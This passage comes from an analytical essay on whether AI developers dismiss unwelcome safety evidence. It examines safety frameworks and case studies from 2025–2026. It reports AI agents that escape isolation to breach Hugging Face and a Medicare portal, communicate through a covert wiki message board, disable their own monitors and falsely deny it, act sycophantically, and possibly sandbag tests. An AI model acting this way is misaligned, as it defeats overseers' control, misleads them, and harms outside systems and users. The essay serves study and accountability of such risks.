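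If critics who make the narrower claim redefine the protected belief each time a company admits a danger, no evidence could prove them wrong. A fair test has to start from a belief the company stated before the disputed evidence appeared, and Anthropic's numbered claims make such a test possible.

### Safety frameworks and fantasy documents

Developers set out many of their plans in safety frameworks, which are published policies listing the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such a policy, and the earliest policy dates from September 2023. Most frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behavior, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they differ in where they set thresholds, how often they require tests and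 how much they commit developers to do.

Collman and colleagues come close to calling such frameworks fantasy documents in Clarke's sense. None of the five frameworks they reviewed, published between December 2023 and March 2025, stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions or set up a process for estimating probabilities. The companies listed the dangers they could foresee and planned for each one, but had no method for estimating the rest. Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had not overlooked any substantial threat, yet it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. Alyeska's plan similarly gave detailed answers for a few chosen scenarios but did not estimate the whole risk.

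Their most relevant criticism is that OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate and overrule an alarming test result but gave it no way to detect a dangerous ability that a test had missed. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a test catches the ability 70 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time. A clean result would still leave about an 8 percent chance that the model has the ability.

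Suppose the company repeats the test after every alarm and clears the model if the second result is clean. If the two results are independent, false alarms fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. But the company misses the ability 51 percent of the time, up from 30 percent, and a model it clears has an 11 percent chance of being dangerous. Rechecking alarms is sensible, but a company that rechecks only alarms will be too confident if it does not allow for the extra misses.

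Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with the current level of understanding, so they set a standard that few companies could meet. They also say they can only guess how far the gaps reflect "honest mistakes, habitual practices, motivated reasoning, cynical craft, or other causes." Their critique is evidence that the documents are overconfident, but not that anyone filtered out bad news.

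The documents have also changed since then. OpenAI replaced its 2023 text with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach. Several developers added sections on harmful manipulation in 2025, which partly answers the complaint about persuasive AI. Harmful manipulation is still not among the four capability thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026.

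Version 3.4 addresses other parts of the critique. It requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months that assesses the risk left after precautions and explains whether the benefits justify it. It does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Anthropic also commits to less than it did in the original policy, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, required it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The policy is now less of a fantasy document, because Anthropic claims less control, but it also restrains the company less.

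### The developers' case

Developers can answer that their frameworks commit them to looking for bad news. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. It shares complete reports with at least 200 employees, gives staff anonymous ways to report violations and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. It must have outsiders with no financial interest in the company review some reports, which is close to what Clarke recommended. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for ways around the company's own biological weapons filters. By October 2026 Anthropic had concluded that the system met the company's goal of at least matching the outsiders it pays to find such flaws.

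The reports do contain bad news. The August report disclosed the lapse described in Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and, according to that article, downgraded the company's own verdict from February. Anthropic also raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). These disclosures show that Anthropic does not filter out everything unwelcome. The downgrade also means that the February verdict was too favorable.

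The value of these promises depends on who can act on the findings, especially when a bad result would delay a release. Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside review is mandatory only if a report has important redactions and covers models that could automate AI research, or if a trust that helps govern the company requests it. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the group saw the dissent as an exercise. They also ask what use a test is if executives release a product that fails it.

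### Evidence that nobody collected

The argument depends on companies having had warnings to dismiss. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build agentic products, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out several steps on their own. The participants ranked risks to their products and mapped the causes and consequences of one risk, along with their precautions against it. Nineteen raised the risk of inaccurate models, whose errors can compound over many steps, and eight raised the risk of agents breaking their rules. A security team had caught one participant's agent trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level directory of a computer's files.

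The developers were less alert to wider harms such as job losses. They relied on their own judgment, their experience with older kinds of AI and what their colleagues knew. They also lacked resources for assessing risks and reliable ways to check whether their precautions worked. People in that position can underestimate a danger without dismissing any warnings. Better guidance would help them, but it would do little for managers who already have a warning and explain it away.

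Business pressure did affect what the IBM developers worked on. They prioritized risks that threatened performance, adoption or clients, and hesitated to take precautions that would reduce a product's value or conflict with its schedule. But they were choosing among risks they acknowledged, which is closer to a knowing trade-off than to disqualification. They also build products on existing models, whereas the companies that train the most capable models employ large safety teams and so have less excuse for not knowing which risks to look for.

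Those companies can still lack evidence for technical reasons. Collman and colleagues warn that highly capable models will probably be able to deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If a test misses an ability because of sandbagging, managers have no result to explain away. The case is different if managers decline to run an available test because they expect an unwelcome result, or choose tasks on which the model is likely to do badly. An investigator could tell these cases apart only by learning which tests the company considered and why it rejected some of them.

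## Decisions at AI companies put to the test

Showing that a company dismissed a particular warning requires evidence from a specific decision, not just arguments about incentives. This section examines four decisions from 2025 and 2026 that left some public record, to see whether in each case the company discounted evidence against a settled belief in its own safety because of what that evidence implied.

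### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the problem. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

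A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through review. OpenAI ran automated tests, checked for safety problems and gave the new model to a small number of users to compare their reactions (an A/B test). Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions OpenAI called "vibe checks", which were meant to catch problems the other tests might miss.

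The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." OpenAI released the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call."

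The favorable numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI initially saw a 10 percent chance that the update had a serious flaw, and that the testers' unease was three times as likely with such a flaw as without one. The unease should raise that estimate to 25 percent. Users' approval should not change it if they would have liked the model equally often with or without the flaw. OpenAI instead based its decision on their approval. It had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, which it thinks may have contributed to the sycophancy. Its A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of rating.

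OpenAI evidently believed the update was good enough to release, and the testers gave it some evidence to the contrary. It is less clear whether OpenAI discounted their unease because the implication was unwelcome. Like the supervisor at North Battleford, it may have been following a general rule of trusting measurements over impressions. If it would also have held back a model that testers loved but that scored badly, it was treating good and bad news alike. But that defense is weaker here, since OpenAI had set up the hands-on sessions to find what the measurements missed, then overruled the testers because the measurements looked good. The public facts don't settle the case, though it comes closer to disqualification than any of the others.

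OpenAI then changed the rule that had produced the mistake. It committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The company learned quickly in part because users could see the failure within days, unlike the rare catastrophes that made Clarke doubt such learning.

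### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. Agents running on these models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe several earlier warning signs.

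| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
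| July 4–5 | Agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service | The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and seems to have trusted it. The company ran the models there without many of the protections it gives customers. It already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

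The company blames weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early signs. That would make the breach a failure of foresight in Turner's sense, because one team had part of the warning and the people in charge never saw it. This explanation fits the leaders who handled the July outage, but it fits June 27 less well, because responders had already traced the alert to the message board and on-call staff still let the test continue.

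The public accounts do not give the staff's reasons, so it is impossible to decide whether this was disqualification. If similar alerts had usually proved harmless, letting the test run may have been a reasonable mistake, like that of the Scottish water operators who ignored genuine alarms after many false ones. It would have been disqualification if the staff had accepted a quiet log as proof that the isolation worked but demanded much stronger evidence that it had failed. OpenAI's own judgment has also shifted with hindsight. In its technical report, quoted by Axios, the company conceded that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its summary of the same day it wrote "should have."

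OpenAI found some of the evidence only after the breach, when it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. The company found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment as the run went on, and that training had reinforced the behavior. If this trend had not yet been measured in June, nobody could have dismissed it then.

OpenAI's most relevant reform is that responders to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the presumption Clarke found in Alaska, that a risk was harmless until proven dangerous. OpenAI also paused some of its training, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behavior. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "I think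 it is a good time to slow down." These steps are good evidence that the company took the danger seriously by August, but they reveal little about how its staff weighed the alert in June.

### Late notice to outsiders

On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI told the government on September 10 by emailing an address the public can use to report security problems. Officials were furious about the delay, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026).

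OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for much of that time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company's security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI therefore took up to eight weeks to notice the breach, which points to poor monitoring, and then knew about it for about four weeks without telling Australia, which points to late disclosure.

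OpenAI explained the second delay by saying it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account. It has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). An outsider can reasonably doubt the explanation, but a company can keep quiet about a breach it believes happened. The security team had recorded what happened, and its email offered supporting evidence and described how the model had gained access. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI dismissed the finding, so the third condition is not met.

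OpenAI also stayed quiet for weeks about its agents' use of a German wiki as a message board, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. According to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*, the company acknowledged the episode after Reuters had reported it, and said that the industry lacked clear standards for disclosing such behavior. A lack of standards might explain why a company is unsure when to speak, but it does not stop the company from speaking early.

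Late disclosure can still contribute to disqualification elsewhere. Other developers cannot learn from a failure they don't know about, and regulators may take the silence as a sign that all is well, as the companies and agencies in Alaska did with the lack of opposition to the tankers.

### A "benign" explanation

In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine programming work had weakened the systems that monitored them. On October 3 an agent took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. Three days later OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed its monitor while making one program match another, then told the user that it had not.

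OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents tried too hard to finish the job. It also admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation," according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The models may instead have some tendency to evade monitoring, which would be more worrying. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

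The evidence is mixed. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them, which fits the benign explanation. The false denial fits it less well, because an agent that thought it had permission had no obvious reason to hide what it had done. But agents also misreport their work by mistake, so one false statement does not establish a motive.

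OpenAI left both possibilities open and said it was developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. A company using the heuristic would probably have accepted the reassuring explanation and stopped investigating. On the public evidence, the October cases do not meet the test for the heuristic, because OpenAI had not concluded that the behavior was harmless. How it treats the results of its own tests will be more revealing. If it accepts a clean result as proof that the agents meant no harm but finds reasons to doubt a bad one, it will be applying the double standard.

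### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview counts against the diagnosis because the company acted on unwelcome evidence about its own product. In April 2026 it decided against a general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It instead gave access to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software, in a program called Project Glasswing.

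Calling a product too dangerous to sell can be good advertising, so Anthropic may have had mixed motives. But the danger it cited was real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If Anthropic erred, it overstated the danger, whereas the disqualification heuristic predicts that developers will understate it.

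About two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. These safeguards would have made little sense if Anthropic had decided that the hacking ability was harmless. The company still treated the ability as dangerous but had come to believe that it could control it, even though the release could look as if commercial pressure had led the company to dismiss its own warning.

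That new belief has to be tested separately. An investigator would want to know how often the safeguards failed in trials before the release, and whether Anthropic examined reports of failure more skeptically than reports of success. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it acted on bad news about what its model could do in the wrong hands, so that decision does not meet the test. But the decision does not answer either question about the safeguards.

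A company can be cautious about customers and still be complacent about dangers in its own laboratory. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### The resignation of David Robinson

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. In October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic saying that OpenAI's "culture is broken." The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough."

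Robinson's main target was what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that those failures are growing as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). The sycophantic update is an example of the method going well, since OpenAI found the fault and withdrew the model within days. But Robinson argues that a serious enough failure might not leave time for a correction.

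The fullest account of the essay is *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational Chinese-language article from the financial news site 华尔街见闻. By its account, Robinson wrote that he had never knowingly met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, and that people at OpenAI were too busy sprinting to give much thought to major changes. He also wrote that after the Hugging Face breach, a monitor raised an alarm but nobody stopped the training run for two and a half hours. He wanted AI companies to borrow methods from aviation and nuclear power, and thought the push for safety would have to come from outside.

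OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. It could cite the training it paused that summer as evidence. But a company's safeguards can improve and still become less adequate if its models improve faster, so the reply does not answer Robinson's main complaint.

Robinson deserves more weight than an ordinary critic because he had worked closely on the company's safety evidence. His essay shows that at least one person in that position thought OpenAI was taking too little care. It also contains claims that others could check, such as the delay in stopping the training run. But people who are satisfied with a company's precautions seldom resign in protest, so public resignations are a skewed sample of employees' views. His essay alone cannot establish how common his view was or what the executives believed.

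The essay also describes something broader than disqualification. If OpenAI has a settled belief of the kind Robinson criticizes, it is that the company can fix problems as they appear. Larger failures are evidence against that belief, but staff who are too rushed to consider major changes, or who lack experience with dangerous technology, may never weigh that evidence. Robinson's account makes disqualification more plausible but doesn't show that it happened, and the case is undecidable.

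The evidence on whether OpenAI shuts out its critics is mixed. Shortly before Robinson left, news organizations reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch, its source for the resignation, reported no connection between the two events. In September, according to 华尔街见闻, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee, which has the final say on safety decisions. Christiano had warned of a serious risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near future, and Robinson quoted him in his essay.

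### What outsiders can see

In all these cases, outsiders can see what the company decided and the reasons it published, but little of how its staff weighed the evidence. Most of what outsiders know about that comes from the companies' own accounts, written afterward. OpenAI could have said much less about the sycophantic update. It described the testers' unease in its second post, after the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had criticized the first as "relatively thin."

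Companies that explain their mistakes in detail give critics more evidence to use against them. After the Hugging Face breach, an outside expert told Scientific American that some companies may not have been as forthcoming as OpenAI. All but one of the cases here concern OpenAI, which may reflect how much it has disclosed as well as how it behaves.

The Australian breach shows the difference internal records make. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age used to build a timeline of how officials received the warning, checked it and passed it on. The timeline has no entries for OpenAI between the date by which its security team had documented the breach and the email the company sent four weeks later.

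More records may emerge. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. Notes or messages from June 27 would be better evidence of why the on-call staff let the test continue than anything OpenAI wrote after the breach.
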